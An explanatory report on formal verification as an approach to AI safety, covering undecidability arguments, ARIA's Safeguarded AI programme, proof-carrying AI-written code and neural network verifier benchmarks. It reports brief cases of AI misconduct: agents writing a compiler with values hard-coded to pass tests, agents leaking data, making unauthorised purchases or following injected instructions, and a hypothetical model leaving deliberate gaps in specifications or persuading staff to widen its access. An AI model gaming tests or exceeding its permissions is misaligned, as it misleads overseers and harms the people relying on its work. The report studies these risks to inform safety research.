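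*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a design could work. Developers start with components that they have proved safe and combine them only through operations that preserve safety, which yields infinitely many systems with proofs. The paper also notes that an ordinary feed-forward network always stops and has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so the five ACAS Xu inputs would give about 10⁴⁸ cases if each were a 32-bit number. Verifying a fixed network is therefore decidable but can take too much computation. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. An agent that calls a model in a loop might never stop, but limiting the number of steps prevents this.

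Journalists have often missed the distinction. After Alfonseca and colleagues published *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, many summaries presented it as proof that complex AI cannot be designed without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, warned that this reading would also rule out formal verification, a well-established field.

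The newest version of the argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. He proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next modification, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But the theorem doesn't rule out a gatekeeper that refuses any modification without a new proof, though such a gatekeeper would also reject some safe changes.

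In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concedes that developers could design a system with safety in mind instead of testing an arbitrary one. He expects Rice's theorem to matter anyway, because most AI researchers do not work on safety and many doubt there is a risk. That is a claim about incentives, which a theorem about computation cannot support.

### Four claims that evidence could refute

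Apart from the appeals to undecidability, the sceptics' case consists of four empirical claims about what people can build and will pay for.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Computation grows too fast with network size | Someone proves a useful safety property of a network with billions of weights, over more inputs than anyone could test, for the arithmetic its chips actually perform, and for less than the network cost to train |
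| Closed-loop proofs do not survive rich environments | A learned controller operates for months among people and other machines under a proof, or a series of renewed proofs, whose assumptions hold throughout, and failures stay within the proven bound |
| Nobody can write down the requirement | Experts formally define a broad harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen, and hostile reviewers find no serious harm that the definition permits and few useful activities that it forbids |
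| A guarantee would come too late or cost too much | A leading developer releases a frontier system that needs a checked proof for every dangerous action, before unverified systems cause a catastrophe, and customers still choose it over unverified rivals |

The first claim, if true, would rule out proofs about the weights of large models but would not affect gatekeepers or verified code. The third threatens every version of the proposal. The fourth could hold even if the other three are false, and Omohundro partly accepts it, since he expects society to replace its insecure infrastructure only after large-scale attacks using AI have begun.

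A bet between Hatfield-Dodds and an advocate tests the last two claims on a small scale. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) had proposed, among other projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered odds of up to ten to one against it. To win, the advocate needs a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then resist expert attempts to pick it until the end of 2027. Readers immediately began to discuss what counts as picking, and one suggested excluding a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. In a later comment, the advocate put the chance of winning below 10 percent because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

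## The case for proving the software around the model and the code it writes

Everyone in this dispute accepts that people can verify some ordinary software, and the third camp builds on that. It would prove properties of the software around the neural network, the code the network writes, and the infrastructure that a rogue AI or a criminal might attack, while leaving the network itself unverified.

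### More code than people can check

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile large database programs, but nobody was proving it correct, and de Moura says it contained values hard-coded only to pass the tests. Human review can also miss serious bugs, as it did for two years with Heartbleed, which exposed the private communications of millions of people. De Moura also worries that someone could tamper with a model's training data to plant subtle flaws in everything the model writes.

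De Moura, who created Lean, wants AI to deliver a proof along with its code. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) says he would also rather have a proof than a human review. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann imagines that people will eventually stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code that compilers produce.

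This approach relies heavily on the proof checker. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one, but an AI that tries millions of proofs may find a bug that lets one through. De Moura's remedy is to check each proof with several programs written by different people, so that an invalid proof would have to get past all of them. Lean (2026) lists such checkers in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and anyone can submit another.

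De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed", which is true only if the specification is good. In one of his examples, an AI rewrites an encryption library and the new code passes every test, but its running time depends slightly on the secret key, so an attacker could work out the key by timing it. Requiring a proof that the running time is independent of the key would expose this flaw, but someone would have to think of requiring it.

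One of de Moura's colleagues had a general-purpose model translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove this about it:

decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d, for all data d under 2³⁰ bytes and every compression level ℓ.

Users want this property, but a program that left the data unchanged would also have it. The theorem also doesn't cover files the program didn't compress itself, including any an attacker has crafted. The translated library passed zlib's existing tests, which cover some of what the theorem leaves out.

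As a shortcut for writing specifications, De Moura suggests that engineers write a slow program that is obviously correct and have AI write a fast one, with a proof that the two always give the same output. This would work for many algorithms, but not for Dodds's web browser, because nobody knows exactly what the slow version should do.

### Closing off attacks

AI has also made it easier to find flaws in software people already use. According to ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

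Ammann supports defenders using the same models to find and patch flaws, but argues in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that this leaves attackers ahead. Better bug-finding helps both sides about equally, but defenders also have to install each patch, often on old systems they can't easily switch off. She would rather rule out whole classes of bugs at once.

ARIA's argument that proofs can do this starts from the fact that an attacker who works purely over a network can only send bits. The attack succeeds if some sequence of bits drives a program into a state that its designers did not intend. If a specification describes the permitted states, and a proof shows that no input can take the program outside them, no such sequence exists. This is true regardless of the attacker's intelligence or goals, so nobody has to predict either for future AI systems.

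Some practical evidence for this comes from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran between 2012 and 2017. It built formally verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break the software. However, they did not have today's AI, and specialists took years to write such proofs.

Even complete success in verifying software would leave a lot of cybercrime. ARIA's argument excludes phishing and other tricks played on people, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover, which require only sending data to the target, account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. Attackers can also target the layers beneath the verified code. A compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program, and the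 processor may not behave as described in its hundreds of pages of written documentation.

Ammann compares the work ahead to the effort before the year 2000, when programmers fixed old software that stored years as two digits. The comparison is a little too favorable to her plan, because those programmers knew exactly which mistake they were looking for and fixed it by finding and patching, the method she considers insufficient.

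### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme originally had three parts: tools for writing world models and proofs, machine learning research to build AI systems that could use the tools, and applications such as the electricity grid. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do the machine learning research.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that part, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. Dalrymple quickly agreed when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

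Dalrymple wanted to show what the tools could do by building a formally verified firewall to protect connections between two points on the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections, but many now go over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

ARIA then cut back the applications part as well. Nine teams were starting work on it in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let these projects finish but dropped the second round of funding for physical systems. That round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, at a time when it still seemed possible that developers would not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA says events have since proved this wrong.

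Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and in May 2026 her second thesis set out the new plan, which moves the £18 million into the tools. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She still hopes to extend the work to power grids and medical devices later. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists active research on certifying AI agents.

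The call for proposals that followed offered £20 million. ARIA planned to fund three to six teams to build verified components and one independent team to attack them. In each eight-week cycle, the builders would work for six weeks and the attackers for one, and everyone would spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

One of ARIA's example targets, the control plane of a WireGuard network, resembles Dalrymple's firewall. WireGuard is a program that creates encrypted connections between devices, and companies use it to build private networks. The control plane is the software that decides which devices may connect to which. An attacker might try to register their own device, or keep using a stolen one after the company has revoked its access. The specification would require that only authorised devices can find and reach the machines that the company's policy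 allows. A proof could use induction, showing that the requirement holds when the network starts and that every registration, key change, policy change and revocation preserves it. ARIA would let the team assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company issues identities to the right people.

ARIA planned to start the projects on 1 September 2026. In early December, it was still promising on its funding page to name the successful teams "in the coming months", and the call remained open for more builders. ARIA has not yet published any of the attackers' reports, which will be the first real test of the new plan.

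ARIA's decision to stop is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers can work. ARIA stopped before anyone had tried to run a grid with a proven safety guarantee, and it cited the pace of AI and the lack of international agreement, not a technical failure. The decision does support the sceptics' fourth claim, that a guarantee would come too late, since frontier models outpaced the plan less than two years after ARIA published it.

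### What the proofs leave out

If a company verifies its WireGuard control plane and then gives an AI agent an authorised device, the proof guarantees that the agent can reach only the machines the policy allows. It doesn't limit what the agent does on those machines. The agent could still delete a database it has permission to edit, or persuade an employee to widen the policy. Similarly, a proof about the software that runs a model, another of ARIA's suggested targets, could show that outsiders can't steal the weights and that one customer can't read another's prompts, but it wouldn't show whether the model is deceptive.

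In *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Erik Meijer proposes extending proofs to some of these actions. He is responding to incidents in which AI agents leaked data, made purchases without permission or followed instructions that an attacker had inserted into their input. In his design, an agent submits a plan before it acts, and an SMT solver checks the plan against the company's rules. An SMT solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If a rule requires approval for payments over £500, the solver checks whether the plan could make such a payment without approval. De Moura, who wrote Z3, a leading SMT solver, before Lean, now warns against relying on solvers for verified software. He objects that they return only a pass or a fail, which gives an AI little to learn from, and that an update to the solver can break old proofs. These objections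 matter less for Meijer's purpose, because each plan needs to be checked only once.

Meijer's design resembles a gatekeeper, but it checks the agent's plan against business rules rather than a model of the world. It can stop an unapproved payment but can't check whether an approved one will fund something harmful. Much of what people ask of AI, such as medical advice, also has no formal rules to check against.

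Guaranteed safe AI has no such rules either, but its advocates draw a different conclusion. *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* presents the approach as meant for AI systems that might be able to model and exploit human psychology, which would make them unsafe to talk to directly. A strict gatekeeper would stop people using such a system for anything that lacks a proof, whereas the third camp would let them keep using it without formal assurance. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how much economically valuable work would be possible under the stricter rule, and by Dalrymple's later estimate, most of it would not be.

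The narrower plan also depends more on trustworthy AI than its slogans suggest. ARIA's call says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", which is true of proofs. But Ammann also wants AI to help people write the specifications, and she acknowledges that trust will concentrate there as proofs become easier to produce. She concedes in her thesis that how much people can gain from AI in this work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. Kleppmann also expects AI to translate between English and formal language, and he calls the risk of losing something in translation manageable. That seems reasonable for honest mistakes, but a model could also leave a gap deliberately by proposing a specification that looks complete and isn't. Ammann is funding tools that would help people spot such gaps by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

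Dalrymple now openly relies on some AI systems being aligned. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he expects both rogue systems and large numbers of aligned ones, and he hopes that formal tools will let the aligned systems prove things to each other and defend themselves together. He is confident that there will be enough aligned systems because of his own long conversations with models, evidence he admits he can't pass on to anyone else. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, according to Transformer. Its article, *No, alignment isn’t solved*, argues that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved.

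Tegmark accepts most of the third camp's methods, and he is involved in a project to verify the messaging app Signal. But the third camp expects to deploy powerful neural networks alongside verified programs, while he would deploy only the programs. His approach would remove most of the gaps described above, since no unverified agent would be running on the company's network. It would also require rival developers to agree to keep their strongest models out of use, and Dalrymple has given up on that kind of agreement.

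## Do proofs about neural networks keep up with network size?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks even a small language model is far too large for neural network verifiers, the programs that prove or refute a property of a trained network over a whole set of inputs. These programs have improved a great deal since 2017, and some questions about ACAS Xu that once took days now take seconds. But the largest networks they can handle are still thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and they prove only very narrow properties of those networks.

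### How a verifier bounds a network

The toy network from earlier has one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose a verifier has to prove that y is never more than 1.

One approach is to encode the problem exactly. The verifier combines the network's equations with the condition y > 1 and uses a solver to check whether they can all hold at once. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property is proved. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) is an SMT solver of this kind. It initially lets nodes violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a node into its two cases (on and off) only if the repairs keep failing.

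Mixed-integer programming does the same job with a switch δ for each node, which has to be 0 or 1. If a node receives a value z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, its output a obeys

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and setting δ = 0 forces a = 0, which reproduces ReLU exactly. But the solver may have to try a huge number of combinations of δ values.

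Bound propagation avoids the switches by computing limits on the network's values, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each node's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it treats the nodes as independent, although one outputs 1 only when x = 1 and the other only when x = −1.

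Better verifiers keep track of x by using straight lines. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the line that joins its endpoints, so

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding these makes x cancel and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting any cases. (The mixed-integer encoding gives the same lines if δ can be a fraction.)

Bounding each ReLU with straight lines doesn't always give a tight bound on the output. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) in two separate nodes and subtracts the second from the first, so the output is always 0. To bound the output from above, the verifier needs an upper line for the first node, (x + 1)/2, and a lower line for the second, which can be αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. The bound is 1 when α = 0 and 1/2 when α = 1/2. No slope gives a bound below 1/2, because at x = 0 the upper line is at 1/2 and every lower line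 is at 0.

The remedy is branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. Both nodes output x when x is zero or more and 0 when x is negative, so the difference is 0 in both cases.

| Method | Upper bound on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | Upper bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| Straight lines | 1 | 1/2 |
| Splitting at x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
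| True maximum | 1 | 0 |

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines lines with splitting. The α stands for slopes like the one above, which the verifier tunes automatically, and the β stands for multipliers that incorporate each case's defining condition into the bounds. Most of the computation is the same kind of matrix arithmetic used to run the network, so it suits graphics processors (GPUs).

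### Why the number of cases can explode

A verifier needs to split a ReLU node only if the node's input could be either positive or negative over the set of inputs being checked. Each such node has two cases, so k of them have up to 2ᵏ combinations. In the toy network, two of the four combinations occur only at x = 0, so two cases are enough. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 nodes, and 2³⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Branch and bound is practical only because good bounds settle most cases before the verifier has split every node.

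When bounds don't help, each undecided node doubles the work, so a thousand times as much computing power handles only about ten more undecided nodes (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network violates a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

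The standard way to show this is to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, a node computing ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such node per clause and adds up their outputs. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, it uses two more nodes per variable to compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which for x between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends, and adds these up in a second total. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A verifier that could quickly check any network for such an input could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists think no method can do that.

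Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns the general problem, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, or that difficulty grows with the number of parameters (the weights and other numbers adjusted during training). Even the puzzles are not always hard. The verification competition VNN-COMP includes 100 random ones, with up to 100 variables each, and four verifiers solved them all in 2026 without trying anything like 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far proofs can scale.

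### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related problems are grouped into benchmarks, and the time limits within each benchmark should total no more than six hours. Every team uses a rented machine of the same price, with at most one GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" or running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Seven verifiers completed the 2025 competition, and α,β-CROWN won.

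It won again the following July, against twelve others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. This result is weak evidence about large networks, because almost a third of the problems came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each.

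The results for individual benchmarks are more informative. These are α,β-CROWN's:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
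| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved a lot on ACAS Xu. The original checks of its ten specifications took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem, and three verifiers solved all 186 problems. One of them, PyRAT, took between one and three seconds on each of the first 45. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but a lot also comes from better bounds and splitting.

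VGG16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the competition. Its benchmark tests whether small changes to an image can make the network misclassify it. Resistance to such changes is called local robustness, and most of the image benchmarks test it. The changes range from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues don't list how many values change in each problem, but the running times suggest that the problems fall into two very different groups. α,β-CROWN proved fifteen of the properties in under half a minute each and needed more than 17 minutes for each of the other three. One other verifier proved one of those three, and the rest proved none.

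Each of these proofs covers a single image and slightly altered versions of it. The eighteen proofs about VGG16 therefore don't show that the network is robust on any other image, or that it classifies dogs correctly in general.

The transformers are the most relevant to frontier AI because language models use the same basic design. They are among the smallest networks in the table, yet α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of 200 problems. Each problem allowed every colour value in a tiny image to change by 1/255, which is one step of brightness on an ordinary screen. The α,β-CROWN team, who proposed the benchmark, had already made the networks easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation is easier to verify because, after training, it only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, whereas layer normalisation divides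 by a quantity that depends on the input. The team had also removed the images that a basic verifier could easily handle, so the failure rate overstates the difficulty of a typical image.

### Why parameter count misleads

The difficulty of a proof depends more on how many nodes the permitted changes leave undecided, and how loose the bounds are by the time they reach the output, than on the network's size. VGG16 is about two thousand times as large as the transformers, but a slight change to one pixel leaves almost all of its nodes in the same state. The network then behaves almost like a linear function, which is easy to bound however many parameters it has.

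The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN finished each one in under eight seconds. A verifier can cut a two-dimensional input region into small squares and bound the network's output on each. That doesn't work with thousands of inputs, because halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The size of the permitted change to the input can matter as much as network size. The 93 proofs for MetaRoom are for networks with up to 7.4 million parameters that recognise objects in a room. But they only cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of around a four-thousandth of a degree, which are smaller than those of any real robot's camera.

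Depth also makes bounds looser, because each layer starts from the bounds of the one before. If each layer doubled the width of an interval relative to the true range, the interval would be about a million times too wide after twenty layers. Transformers are also harder to bound because their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities together, and a straight line fits a product less well than it fits ReLU. The traffic sign networks use a function that jumps between −1 and 1, and no verifier proved any property of them.

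How a network was trained can matter more than its size. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained by a method that rewards provable robustness, using 10,000 images for each classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One design ran out of time on 14.3 percent of images when trained for changes of up to 2/255, but on only 1.3 percent when trained and tested with changes of up to 8/255. Training for larger changes seems to make it easier to either prove the network robust or find a counterexample. However, accuracy fell from 85 to 58 percent.

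This is a serious limitation, since developers want networks that are both accurate and verifiable. The simplified transformers classify only about 60 percent of their test images correctly, although the images come from ten categories. The most accurate of Kaulen's networks gets 85 percent right, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 60 percent of the images.

The difficulty of verifying a network can change even when its behaviour doesn't. ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to compute the same function with more undecided nodes. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, while PyRAT solved 94. Rewriting a network without changing its function can presumably sometimes make it easier to verify, too.

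### The distance to frontier models

In 2017 Katz and colleagues worked with networks of 13,000 parameters. In 2022 the competition added VGG16, which has 138 million, about ten thousand times as many, and it was still the largest network there in 2026. The photograph classifiers also date from 2022, and the α,β-CROWN team has since made a similar benchmark less complex by dropping two of its four original networks. The simplified transformers were added in 2023 and haven't grown.

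Meanwhile, language models have grown much larger. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two simplified transformers. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each word fragment it processes, but that is still more than 200 times as many as VGG16 has.

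Researchers have started to apply related methods to real language models, though less rigorously. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds on the next word fragment that GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, will predict after tiny changes to its internal representation of a text. The method multiplies its estimate of the error by a safety factor, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 because the lower factor had allowed some false results. They found no more false results in 450 sampled checks, but these checks do not prove that the bounds always hold.

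The competition may understate what is possible, because it gives each verifier one modest GPU and usually a few minutes per problem, while a leading AI company has hundreds of thousands of far better chips. More hardware would help with bound propagation, which is mostly matrix arithmetic. It would help much less where the bounds are too loose and the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

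AI may also speed up the research, though so far it has made good verifiers much easier to build without making them work on much larger networks. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which several universities had developed over years, and it never gave a wrong answer. However, Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, and it hit the same limits as α,β-CROWN. It proved 111 of the 200 transformer properties and none about traffic signs.

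Researchers have expanded the range of properties they verify more than the size of the networks. In 2026 the competition adopted a richer specification language, which can describe two runs of a network or two different networks at once. A specification can require, for example, that raising an input never lowers the output, or that a compressed network agrees with the original. These properties could be more useful than robustness around one image, but the verifier has to bound two sets of nodes, one for each run.

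### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen verifiers lost points in 2026 for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, lost points on 955 problems, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, lost points on 94. α,β-CROWN lost points once, on a benchmark designed to expose verifier errors.

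That benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains false properties whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and Vibecheck 39, but no other verifier found more than 14. This is a reason for caution about the competition's other results, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They count a property as proved if a verifier reports a proof and no verifier produces a valid counterexample.

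SobolBox, one of the competition's entrants, searches for counterexamples by sampling and reports that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with proving 204 properties, including 115 about ACAS Xu. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it received credit for nine, more than any genuine verifier.

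The same weakness casts doubt on the best transformer result. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, at a little over a second each, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT's result would be a breakthrough if correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed almost every image with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. A program that answered "holds" every time would also have scored 200. Elsewhere, ACT did much worse than the leaders, proving only one of the 50 true properties in the logic puzzles and losing points for ten answers on other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's 123 is a safer estimate of what verifiers can do with these networks.

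Rounding makes results uncertain even when they are reported honestly. Szász and colleagues showed that a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be false of the network that actually runs. The competition used to allow for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the specification's limits very slightly, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers. In 2026 the organisers began to require that a counterexample's input obey the limits exactly, and they now test it by running the network with one fixed version of standard software. A counterexample that works only with an output tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against a verifier that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software and hardware.

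Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT does so when it runs on a CPU, but its developers do not claim the same for the GPU version, which is the one that handles large networks.

Companies often run models with fewer bits per number than they used in training, a step called quantisation. A proof about the original network may not hold for the quantised one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that a network can be robust with exact numbers but not after quantisation, or the other way round. A network that is robust at one precision can even fail at a higher one. A proof about a frontier model would therefore have to cover the exact number format in which the company runs it, and changing the format would require a new proof.

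Requiring verifiers to produce checkable proofs is a better safeguard against bugs. For the subtraction example above, the proof would list the two cases, x ≥ 0 and x < 0, and the inequalities that add up to the bound in each case. A small independent checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that the sums are right, using exact fractions. Several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, are working on such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The proofs can be long, since a verifier that splits a problem into a million cases has to write a million small proofs. The checker also still verifies the ideal network unless someone models the rounding.

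### What would show that the gap is closing

Verifying another large network would not be enough to show that proofs keep up with network size, because almost any network is easy to verify if the allowed changes to its input are small enough. A more convincing experiment would be to train a series of transformers in the same way, each twice the size of the last, and prove the same property of each. If the work needed for the proofs grew roughly in line with network size over ten doublings, while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary networks, Hatfield-Dodds's objection would be much weaker. If the work grew much faster, or the proofs could only cover smaller input changes at each step, the objection would be stronger than it is now. VNN-COMP can't yet provide this evidence because its networks differ in too many ways at once, though its organisers are considering benchmarks designed to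 track progress from year to year.

An earlier sign would be a proof about an ordinary, unsimplified transformer with a dozen layers, layer normalisation and normal accuracy. The proof should cover a region that matters in practice, such as every image a camera could take within a few centimetres of a given position, and it should hold for the arithmetic the chips perform. An independent program should be able to check it. No entry in the 2026 competition met even the first condition.

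## Do proofs about reinforcement learning controllers survive larger worlds and longer runs?

A verifier in VNN-COMP has to bound a network's outputs once, but a closed-loop verifier has to bound them again at every step, over an estimated set of states. Researchers can do this for some reinforcement learning controllers, but most of the proofs below cover systems with two to twelve state variables and runs of six to fifty steps.

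### Safe steps, unsafe runs

Suppose one car is following another on a motorway. The car in front holds a steady 28 metres per second. The follower is doing 32 and can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second. Even under full braking, it closes the gap by 8 metres before it slows to the front car's speed. Once the gap is shorter than that, no policy can prevent a crash. But a verifier that checks only the next tenth of a second will keep reporting that the car is safe until just before the impact.

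Marzari and colleagues call this kind of check step-wise, and most tools in their survey work this way. Researchers can run these checks on a policy with ordinary neural network verifiers, without adapting them. A multi-step proof also needs a model of the environment, and it has to cover whatever states the policy's actions lead to, which may be far from those its designers expected.

### From infinitely many states to a finite model

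One way to cover a whole run is to replace the continuous world with a finite abstraction. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for policies that choose at random between actions, with probabilities that a neural network computes from the state. The environment is a known function E(s, a) that gives the next state. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and F(s, k) the probability of failure within k steps. F is 1 if s is already a failure state, and 0 if it isn't and no steps remain. Otherwise

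F(s, k) = Σ π(a | s) F(E(s, a), k − 1),

where the sum runs over the actions. For a single start state, a computer can simply add up every possible run, and three actions over six steps give only 729 of them. But a range of start positions and speeds contains infinitely many states, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst of them, so the quantity to bound is the supremum of F(s, k) over all start states. (The 2022 paper prints "inf" here, which would pick the safest start state instead. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, correctly have "sup".)

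The method has five steps:

1. Group the start states into regions, such as a rectangle of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the probability of each action across a whole region.
3. If the range of probabilities for any action is wider than a chosen threshold, cut the region in two and bound each piece again.
4. For each piece and each action, compute a new region that contains every state the action could lead to.
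5. Continue from the new regions until k steps are complete.

Step 2 solves the mixed-integer encoding of the ReLU network twice per action, to find the lowest and highest scores that the network gives that action anywhere in the region. The policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^score for one action by the sum of e^score over all actions. If the score for braking lies between 1 and 2, and the score for accelerating between 0 and 0.5, then the probability of braking is at least e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5), or 62 percent, and at most e²/(e² + e⁰), or 88 percent.

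The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The algorithm models the worst case as an opponent who chooses which piece of a region the system is in and picks transition probabilities that fall within the ranges and add up to 1. A region counts as a failure if any of its states is a failure. The algorithm then computes G(R, k), the highest probability of failure within k steps that this opponent can achieve from region R.

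The soundness theorem states that F(s, k) ≤ G(R, k) for every state s in R. The proof is by induction on k. The opponent could always choose the piece that contains s, together with the probabilities that the policy really uses in s. Every real next state lies inside one of the opponent's next regions, so the opponent can do at least as much damage as the real system. (The published proof has the opponent take the top of every range at once. Those numbers can add up to more than 1, but the policy's real probabilities do the job instead.)

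The 2020 version handled policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Randomness came from faults, which made each action happen twice in a row 20 percent of the time. Those probabilities were known exactly, so an ordinary Markov decision process was enough to model the system.

### What the bounds covered

| Problem | Hidden layers | Steps | Abstract states | Minutes | Upper bound on failure |
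|---|---|---|---|---|---|
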